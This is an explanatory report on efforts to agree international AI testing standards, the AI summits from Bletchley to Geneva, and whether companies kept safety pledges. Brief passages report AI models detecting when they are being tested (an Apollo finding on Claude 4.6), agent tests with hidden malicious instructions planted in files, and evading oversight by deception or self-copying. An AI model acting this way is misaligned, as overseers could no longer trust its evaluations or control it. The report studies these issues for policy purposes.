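# International agreement on AI testing standards: the AI summits and their host countries

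## What would an international standard for AI testing consist of?

An international standard for AI testing would be a set of rules, agreed between governments, on how to test advanced AI and what to do with the results. Governments have discussed such rules mainly at a series of summits. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and one will be held in Geneva in June 2027. Governments' testing bodies have also started to work out some of the technical parts together. Much of the disagreement about whether the world needs a standard arises because people use the word for anything from a common glossary to a legal duty backed by inspections.

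### Basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. Evaluations can measure capability, such as whether a model can find flaws in software, or behaviour, such as whether it refuses to write a scam email. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks, which lets people compare models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so the models that count as frontier keep changing.

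A third-party evaluator is a tester independent of the company that built the model. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies how to test it. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023. Eleven jurisdictions have such a body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site. Some have other names, including the British and American institutes, which in 2025 became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but still do this work.

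Even "evaluation" has no settled meaning. The International Network, a group of such institutes, defines it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a set of tasks presented to a model, and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. The glossary by Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is broader still, covering any systematic assessment of a model's performance, vulnerability or potential impacts. A minister told that a model "passed its evaluation" might not know whether it had answered forty multiple-choice questions or undergone several weeks of expert testing.

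The term "standard" is even looser. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) distinguishes a narrow sense, a consensus document approved by a recognised standards body, from a broad one that covers rules from any expert group. It also separates standards, which give rules and processes, from specifications, which set out detailed technical requirements. A standard is enough for a shipping container because it gives the dimensions and loads. Advanced AI also needs specifications, because a standard might tell a developer to test for misuse before release without settling which prompts and scoring to use. Diplomats mostly need the broad sense, in which a testing standard is any agreed rule about tests, including rules on vocabulary, method, pass marks or the duty to test.

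### Five levels of agreement

Governments can agree on testing to different depths. The levels below run roughly in order of how much freedom a government gives up.

1. Shared vocabulary and reporting: the government uses the same words as its partners and discloses the same particulars about every test.
2. Shared methods: its testers run and score the test in the agreed way, even where they would have preferred their own.
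3. Recognition of each other's results: it accepts a partner's result in place of a test of its own.
4. Shared thresholds for action: it commits in advance to respond in an agreed way when a model reaches an agreed score.
5. A binding duty to test, with verification: it compels developers to test and lets others check that they have done so.

### A worked example: does the model refuse to help with fraud?

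Suppose two governments, A and B, each test whether a new model refuses requests for help with fraud. A's institute finds that the model refuses 92% of them, and B's finds that it refuses 71%. Before anyone draws a conclusion about the model, the institutes have to check that they ran the same test.

The example is close to a real case. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a trial in which institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents, meaning models that can take actions with software tools, on tasks that included fraud. Their design shows how many choices lie behind a single percentage. A and B would have to settle at least these:

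| Item | What A and B must settle | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which release, from which provider, with safeguards on or off | Shared reporting to disclose it; shared methods to use the same one |
| Prompts | The wording and number of the requests | Shared methods |
| Languages | Which ones, and who checks the translations | Shared methods |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, attempts per request | Shared reporting to disclose them; shared methods to fix them |
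| Tools | Whether the model can only talk, or can also send emails and move money | Shared methods |
| Scorer | People, a language model or both, and what counts as a refusal | Shared methods |
| Pass mark | The refusal rate the model must reach, and what happens if it falls short | Shared thresholds |
| Who sees the results | A public summary, the full records, or an inspector's access | Shared reporting, recognition and verification respectively |

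Agreement on reporting alone would help. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompts, the settings and the scoring, and to say whether safeguards were on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, would add the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real-world risk. With these records, A and B might learn that their figures are not comparable because A tested the commercial product with its filters running, while B tested the bare model.

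Testers need shared methods to get comparable figures, because small choices in test design matter a great deal. Seah and colleagues turned questions like "how can I do this" into instructions like "do this for me", and supplied simulated tools so that an agent could attempt fraud without harming anyone. A model might refuse to carry out a scam but still explain how one works, or the reverse. So if one tester asks for advice and another asks for action, they are measuring different things.

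Scoring needs the same care. In the joint exercise, when the user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only if it refused outright, and even partial completion was a fail. Other tasks were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. An agent that refused one of these tasks entirely also failed, because it should have done the task and ignored the instruction. A government that treated every refusal as safe would pass those refusals.

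A standard would also need a rule for counting runs that fail for technical reasons. Seah and colleagues divided the number of passes by the total number of tasks. If a model refuses 80 of 100 fraud requests, complies with 10 and crashes on 10, that formula gives a pass rate of 80%. An institute that dropped the crashes from the total would report 89% for the same behaviour.

Institutes increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The joint exercise used two and checked both against human annotators. It covered nine languages, but the developer of one judge claims support only for English. If B runs its fraud test in Korean or Kiswahili with a judge like that, a low score may reflect the judge's weakness rather than the model's. A and B could hardly skip the human check, even though it is slow.

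Some of the gap between them could also be due to chance. Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 80% and each institute draws its own 100 requests at random from one large pool. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so A could easily find 84% and B 76% with the same model and method. Using more requests would narrow the range. Repeating each request would also help, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with its randomness setting at zero.

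Testers can share a method without using identical prompts. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same, while the way testers draw out the answers depends on what they want to learn. If A and B want to know what an ordinary user would meet, they should send the same words. If they want to know what a determined fraudster could extract, each should keep adjusting its prompts until the model stops refusing, and both should follow the same rule for how long and how hard to try. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings to show what a model can do is called capability elicitation. The Network's guidance covers capability tests but not refusal tests, so A and B could borrow its record-keeping but would have to agree on their own definition of a refusal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) showed that two governments can coordinate in this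 way when they aligned the main features of their agent before jointly testing whether it leaked data in 12 routine tasks.

Recognition instead requires trust in the tester, because B would accept A's 92% without running the test again. A checklist in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests what that trust depends on. It includes whether a country's accreditation body, which certifies testers as competent, has joined an international recognition arrangement, and whether the country has an AI cooperation agreement with another government. B would probably also want the full records, but A might hesitate to share them because published prompts can end up in training data and inflate later scores. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours openness with exceptions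 for sensitive material, such as methods of getting round safeguards. For the fraud test, that could mean publishing a summary and sharing the actual prompts only with B's institute.

Agreeing on a test method does not settle the pass mark. If A and B use the same method and both measure a refusal rate of 95%, but A requires 99% and B requires 90%, A will block the model's release and B will allow it. Better measurement would not resolve this, because they disagree about how much fraud to tolerate in exchange for a useful product. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that existing international standards for testing software and machine learning concentrate on procedure and cover acceptable performance in much less detail. It also finds no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates. Bengio and colleagues are more hopeful in the Singapore document, where they suggest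 that even competitors may find it in their interest to share carefully defined thresholds.

A binding duty would determine who has to run the fraud test. The European Union already imposes such a duty within its own market. Its AI Act requires providers of models that it classes as carrying systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and it allows the EU's AI Office to impose fines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the British institute publishes findings but cannot make a developer change anything. The EU case also shows that governments need not adopt the levels in order, since a jurisdiction can impose a duty on its own before agreeing a method or a pass mark with others. An international duty would also need verification, for instance a right for A to rerun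 a sample of the tests that B's developers say they carried out.

### Why governments want common tests, and why some doubt them

The argument for common tests starts with the fact that a company can release a model in dozens of countries at once, and each may want to test it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will object to giving each institute access in a different way, supplying the same information repeatedly and waiting through repeated tests that yield the same evidence. *A five-step roadmap* adds that countries can keep different laws, voluntary or mandatory, and still save companies money if they use similar tests. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that consistent rules in general give companies less opportunity to seek out the most lenient country.

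Some duplication is useful, however. A second institute that repeats the fraud test may catch a bug in the first one's code, or notice that the first one's provider was serving a degraded copy of the model. Institutes can save work by dropping the repeats that add nothing, but they need some experience of repeating tests to know which those are.

A weak test in one country can also expose people in others. The risk is clearest with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and nobody can recall the copies. If country B approves such a model after a poor fraud test, the scam emails will reach people in country A too. This seems the strongest reason for international action, but it supports thresholds and duties more than shared methods, because even an excellent common test would not stop B's release if no one had to run it or act on the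 results.

Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Some models can now detect when they are being tested. A model that detects the fraud test could refuse all 100 requests and still help a real fraudster the next day. The Singapore document cites Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 detected tests so often that Apollo's results could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, roughly whether the model acts as people intend.

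An international rule could lock in a flawed testing method. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report that documents from the International Organization for Standardization take 18 to 36 months to develop, long enough for developers to replace the models the drafters had in mind. A single fixed test also gives every developer the same target to train towards. Several different tests are harder to game, but their results are harder to compare.

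Differences in law and language also limit how far tests can be standardised. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a tool built to a common American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to deploy in Britain. Fraud looks easier to standardise because it is a crime almost everywhere, but countries may still differ over borderline cases such as fake product reviews. A scam that is plausible in one language can also read as nonsense in translation. *A five-step roadmap* therefore recommends a balance between standardisation and local adaptation. In the fraud test, A and B could share a core set of requests and each add some of its own.

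These objections apply mainly to fixing one detailed method or one pass mark too early. They hardly apply to shared vocabulary and reporting, and poor methods are if anything a reason to record exactly what each tester did. Roberts and Ziosi propose a similar division of labour, in which standards bodies set general procedures for well-understood problems while quicker institutions, including the AI safety institutes, work out detailed specifications for new ones.

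### The five summits

Each summit where governments have discussed these questions had a different host and a different official name. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

| Host | Date | Official name | Who attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries, among them the United States and China, and the EU; AI companies and researchers |
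| Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | A small group of leaders by video, then ministers in person; AI companies |
| France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Delegations from more than 100 countries; companies, researchers and civil society |
| India (New Delhi) | February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Delegations from more than 100 countries; companies, researchers and civil society |
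| Switzerland (Geneva) | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Expected: governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society |

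## What have the AI summits agreed about testing?

At the four summits held so far, governments have agreed that frontier models should be tested and that the tests should become more alike. They have not agreed on a particular test, a pass mark or a duty to test. The most specific promises were made at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Companies made the promises that outsiders can check most easily.

None of the summit texts is legally binding, so the strength of a commitment depends largely on its verb. A signatory that "undertakes" to do something has promised to do it, while one that "plans" or "intends" to do it has left itself room not to. One that "recognises" or "affirms" something has only stated a view.

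### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Two texts came out of the Bletchley summit, and far more countries supported the weaker one, the Bletchley Declaration. All 28 countries attending and the European Union supported it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "affirm" that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including through testing. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure harmful capabilities. The signatories themselves promise only an agenda that "will focus on" evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, among other things, and they add that national approaches may differ.

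The governments did not define an evaluation or list what a tester should disclose, so they did not establish even a shared vocabulary or shared reporting. The Declaration matters mainly because the United States and China both accepted that frontier models need safety testing.

The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came from a smaller meeting on the summit's last day between leaders of ten of the 28 countries, the EU and ten AI companies. It has no signatories, because Britain, as chair, wrote down what the participants had recognised, but it is much more concrete than the Declaration. Governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluators test the frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after deployment. They "will plan to" promote consistent approaches and, if they can do so safely, to share results with the countries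 where a model will be deployed. They also plan to work towards shared testing methods and to "develop in due course shared standards".

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A and sells its model in country B. Under this plan, A would make sure the model is tested and share the results with B. B could still run its own tests, because the text preserves the responsibilities of governments where a model is deployed. The plan covers shared methods and the exchange of results, but does not commit governments to recognize each other's results. It sets no date for the standards and names no one to write them.

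A UK government press release described the outcome as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. That is a generous reading, because no government committed to testing any particular model. Eighteen countries that backed the Declaration, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya, were missing from the testing statement. The statement gives no reason for this, but it refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities".

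### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU adopted two texts on the first day in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both, along with a ministerial statement from the second day. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders "support" efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive to promote" cooperation between them. They also call for interoperability, meaning different countries' rules should work together, but say almost nothing about tests.

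The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, goes further. In it, leaders declare a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, partly by making their technical methods compatible. These steps "may include" exchanging or jointly creating evaluations, data sets and scoring criteria, "where appropriate". The leaders also "intend" to promote international standards, and they state an ambition to build what became the International Network of testing institutes. The words "may" and "where appropriate" let each government choose how much to share.

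On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify shared thresholds for action, meaning the points at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks: meaningfully helping non-state groups that seek chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-copying without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

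They also planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines, and they recognised that testing methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. Brazil, China and Ireland backed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are. China is the notable absence, though the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that a Chinese delegation attended in person and joined that day's discussions on AI safety.

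### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made promises at the summit that were firmer than anything the governments said about themselves. In AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, and to show how by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's written policy for finding and controlling severe risks.

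Under the commitments, companies assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable, and check how close the model is to them. If the model reaches a threshold, they follow a procedure set in advance. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, they "commit not to develop or deploy" the model at all.

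This is framed as a threshold for action, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could respond differently to the same score and both keep the pledge. Outside testing is also optional. Companies should consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and must explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". They may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. Under one note, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which makes the pledge easier to enforce in public.

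The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed.

### Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, February 2026

The Paris summit did not produce the threshold proposals that ministers had hoped for. Its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI had about 60 signatories, including China and India, and dealt mostly with the broader themes that France had chosen. (The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is a different document.) On testing, the signatories "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits and add none of their own. Noting a commitment does not renew it, so the statement reaches none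 of the five levels of agreement.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. The British government said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The statement did not contain a testing method, so neither country's objections concerned one.

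Both countries did endorse the New Delhi Declaration. By 21 February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including China, and more did so after the summit. Its supporters favour "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and take note of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Drawing on the same collection might make testers' methods more similar, but its use is voluntary.

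The more specific promise about testing in New Delhi again came from companies. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, AI developers pledged to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures, a concern ministers had raised in Seoul. The pledge addresses a real weakness, since a model that refuses to help with fraud in English may comply in another language. But it included no list of languages, number of tests or deadline, so it is much harder to check than the Seoul commitments, where anyone could see on the due date whether a company had published a framework.

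### Did more signatories mean vaguer promises?

The summits may have gained wider support by agreeing to vaguer texts. The table gives the number of supporters for each text and its most specific statement on testing.

| Text | Supporters | Most specific content on testing | Level of agreement it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Developers' responsibility to test; an agenda that includes evaluation metrics | None |
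| Bletchley testing statement (2023) | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Which government sees to testing, when, and who gets the results | Shared methods, as a plan |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Support for AI safety institutes | None |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Possible joint evaluations, data sets and criteria | Shared methods, as an intention |
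| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Two dangerous capabilities; a plan to identify thresholds before the next summit | Shared thresholds, as a plan |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Published frameworks, thresholds and a promise to halt | Thresholds, but each company's own |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 | Notes earlier commitments | None |
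| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 88 on 21 February 2026, more later | Takes note of a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None; could help with shared methods |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (2026) | AI developers | Stronger evaluation across languages and cultures | None; companies' own practice |

The claim that agreements with more supporters require less of them fits Bletchley well. At the same two-day summit, 28 countries agreed to generalities and ten of them agreed to a plan for testing. The claim also fits the Paris and New Delhi texts, which have the most supporters and require the least of them.

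The exception is Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries wrote a more specific text on testing than ten leaders had in their Declaration the day before, and set themselves a deadline. Vague wording can also deter countries from signing. Britain said it stayed out of the Paris statement partly because the statement was not clear enough.

Which countries took part seems to matter at least as much as how many. China supported the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations, which are general, but none of the three government texts that deal with testing in any detail. The United States supported every government text except the one from Paris. There are too few texts, each with a different host, to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a detailed testing text can attract 27 supporters. The United States and China have not yet both supported one.

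### Did the companies keep the Seoul pledges?

Most signatories published a framework. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows twelve companies with a framework and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The list includes IBM separately, as having summarised its existing practices. Mistral and Z.ai are also among the nine large AI companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither had published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline.

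The pledge required companies to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories a week after the Paris summit and concluded that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled the whole pledge. This was a strict test, since a company could publish a framework and still fail, as Meta did.

The most detailed review is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They scored the twelve published frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by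 OpenAI with 33%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 51%, so technical limits don't fully explain the low scores.

The companies never agreed in Seoul to meet the standards of the nuclear industry, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises. They graded only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a terse framework would score worse than a careless one with a well-drafted framework. The review discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

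The Seoul pledge calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed, but the review scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. According to the review, xAI's draft framework did contain specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity evaluations exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them.

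There are some signs that companies roughly agree on when to test their models, though they have no common view of which results should make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three frameworks and found that all include evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after release.

The promise to halt has weakened most clearly. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would support a pause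 if well-resourced rivals in several countries also stopped, on terms that everyone could verify.

This argument has some merit, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But when the companies promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control, they made no exception for what competitors do. The text does let them revise their approach, so they may still comply with its wording if they explain the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which is harder to reconcile with the text.

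The Future of Life Institute's overall grades show a similar pattern. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Many of the indicators are unrelated to the summits, so the grades measure safety in general. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of the graders share its concerns.

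Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source work. Its models are open-weight, so businesses using them can add the safety controls they need, and it sees a danger in a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. That is a fair objection to parts of the index, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Mistral signed the Seoul commitments as a developer of open-weight models and could have made this argument in one.

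In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public behaviour against eight older pledges, made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was only 17%. The rubric is too different to compare the overall average with SaferAI's 18%, but companies' scores vary just as widely.

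### Did governments get to test models before release?

The first public dispute arose within six months of Bletchley. Four major developers had agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), but Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute access. When Computer Weekly asked about this, the British government replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves" and called the company commitments a historic first, but did not say when the institute would get access.

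The dispute was hard to settle because the Bletchley testing statement contains no promise of access. The companies recognised the importance of collaborating with governments on testing, but the statement does not specify which models they would hand over, how long before release, or with which safeguards removed. Outsiders therefore cannot use the summit's published text to hold the four developers to whatever they agreed.

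Access has since improved, but only at some companies. For its index, the Future of Life Institute looked at who had tested each company's flagship model before release. Anthropic gave the British institute unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and access to the model's written reasoning for tests of cybersecurity and misalignment. OpenAI's testers for GPT-5.5 included the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Google DeepMind and Meta used private evaluators, and the index lists no government institute among them. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI specified none.

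Even where access was good, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous period that any outside tester had was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. It is unclear whether that counts as testing before deployment, because neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts define "deployment".

At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results with the countries where a model would be deployed. But testers need OpenAI's approval to publish details from the period before release, and OpenAI says some of them, including the British and American institutes in some of their work, prefer to keep their full findings private. When both the findings and any exchange of them are confidential, the public in those countries cannot tell whether governments are sharing results as planned.

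## How does the host country shape a summit's agenda?

The summit series has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so each host chooses the themes, invites the guests and drafts the declaration. Other governments can bargain over the wording or refuse to sign. Testing was central to the programme at Bletchley Park, still prominent in Seoul, and marginal in Paris and New Delhi. Ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, but France was hosting it and had other priorities.

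### From the bid to the handover

The most detailed account of how a country becomes host is *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of draft cabinet papers and planning documents by the Swiss ministry responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA), which the government released on request. According to these papers, there is no formal procedure for choosing a host, but the previous, current and next hosts form a loose "troika", and the current host has a say in who follows.

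A country that needs the current host's approval to hold the next summit has little reason to criticise that host's agenda. Switzerland had to campaign for its turn. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, signalled interest at Bletchley and suggested Geneva for 2026 at the Paris summit, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. India took that slot, so the Swiss aimed for 2027. In December 2025 India had still not agreed, and other countries wanted the summit too. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid, covering a stand and an event in New Delhi, an event at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and travel. Swiss officials also co-chaired one of India's working groups. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, according to Digital Watch's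 *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The host then picks the official name. Only the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its name. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes the change of emphasis since then as "from safety, to action, to impact". Switzerland has left the theme out of the name and put it in a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The name may affect whom governments send, although it doesn't commit them to anything. For an "Impact" summit, a government might send officials from its economics ministry rather than its testing institute.

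Themes matter more, because they shape which working groups are set up and what those groups produce. India organised its summit around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. The New Delhi Declaration has a passage on each pillar, and every passage mentions at least one voluntary product, such as a charter, a playbook or a shared platform. Testing came under trustworthy AI, where the product was the Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of tools and benchmarks. If India had made testing a separate pillar, the summit would probably have produced a document about it, even if only a voluntary one.

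The host decides who can take part in the bargaining by controlling the guest list. Britain invited 28 countries to Bletchley but only ten of them to the leaders' meeting on testing. The main summit in Geneva will also be by invitation only. The host also chooses the rank of the guests. The Swiss departments UVEK and EDA recommended a summit of ministers, because hosting presidents and prime ministers would add several million francs in security and protocol costs.

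A summit's date can keep people away. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) quotes a participant in New Delhi who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", since the week overlapped with Chinese New Year. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) treats the low turnout as a sign of geopolitical rivalry. The holiday seems at least as good an explanation, since China still endorsed the declaration.

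The host also writes the first draft of the declaration, so other governments have to argue for changes to it. Britain went further with the Bletchley testing statement, which it issued in its own name as chair.

Side events let a host include a subject without giving it much weight. The New Delhi summit had more than 500 sessions. DGA Group reported that participants at side events talked a great deal about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, while political and business leaders largely left these subjects out of their public discussions.

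Summit budgets vary widely. The Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA put the cost of the British summit at about CHF 43 million and the French one at about CHF 11 million, and planned to spend about CHF 5 million on their own summit. A host with a small budget depends more on others. The ministries intended to concentrate on the core summit and leave the surrounding programme to partners such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva that runs a large annual AI conference.

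Finally, the host helps to choose its successor. India confirmed at its own summit that Switzerland would host next. The United Arab Emirates will follow Switzerland, according to DGA Group. If so, Switzerland had little chance to influence the choice, because its successor was known more than a year before the Geneva summit.

### What each host wanted

Hosts have both foreign policy and domestic aims, and are usually more open about the former. According to UVEK and EDA, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted to draw attention to the speed of AI development and its security risks. Time similarly describes the early summits as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. Britain was also setting up one of the first AI safety institutes, so it could expect to gain influence if testing became an international concern.

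South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit with Britain, so its aims are hard to separate from Britain's. The visible change was in the Seoul Declaration, which *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, summarises as being about "safe, innovative & inclusive AI". The declaration added innovation and inclusion to the goal of safety, and the Seoul texts on testing were still among the most specific of the series.

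France broke more sharply with the earlier agenda. It wanted the summit to discuss how people everywhere could use AI in the public interest, and to promote itself as a centre of technology. According to UVEK and EDA, governments at the Paris summit competed to announce the largest investments, with sums in the hundreds of billions.

India's stated aims were access and development. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promoted the country as a source of affordable technology for a diverse public. The summit was also good for business. According to DGA Group, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had plans worth tens of billions more. Fortune's reporter Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, headlined the result as a "$200 billion boost".

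Switzerland's internal papers are unusually frank about its aims. UVEK and EDA hoped that a summit would show off Swiss research, encourage small firms to use AI, and defend Geneva's position as a home for international organisations. They worried that UN headquarters wanted to move digital policy to New York, and that Gulf and European countries were trying to attract such organisations to their own cities. In September 2026 Rösti said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He may have stressed investment more than usual because he was speaking to a business audience.

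| Host | Stated aim | National interest | Testing on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Attention to rapid progress and severe risks | Influence in a field where it had an early institute | Central, with a leaders' meeting on it |
| South Korea | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added | A role in setting AI policy, shared with Britain | Prominent in the leaders' annex, the ministers' statement and the company commitments |
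| France | AI in the public interest | Investment and a reputation as a technology centre | Marginal; the statement noted earlier commitments |
| India | Access, adoption and development | Investment and a leading voice among developing countries | Part of one chakra out of seven |
| Switzerland | Prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use | Investment and Geneva's standing in diplomacy | No plan announced; it would fit under trustworthy use |

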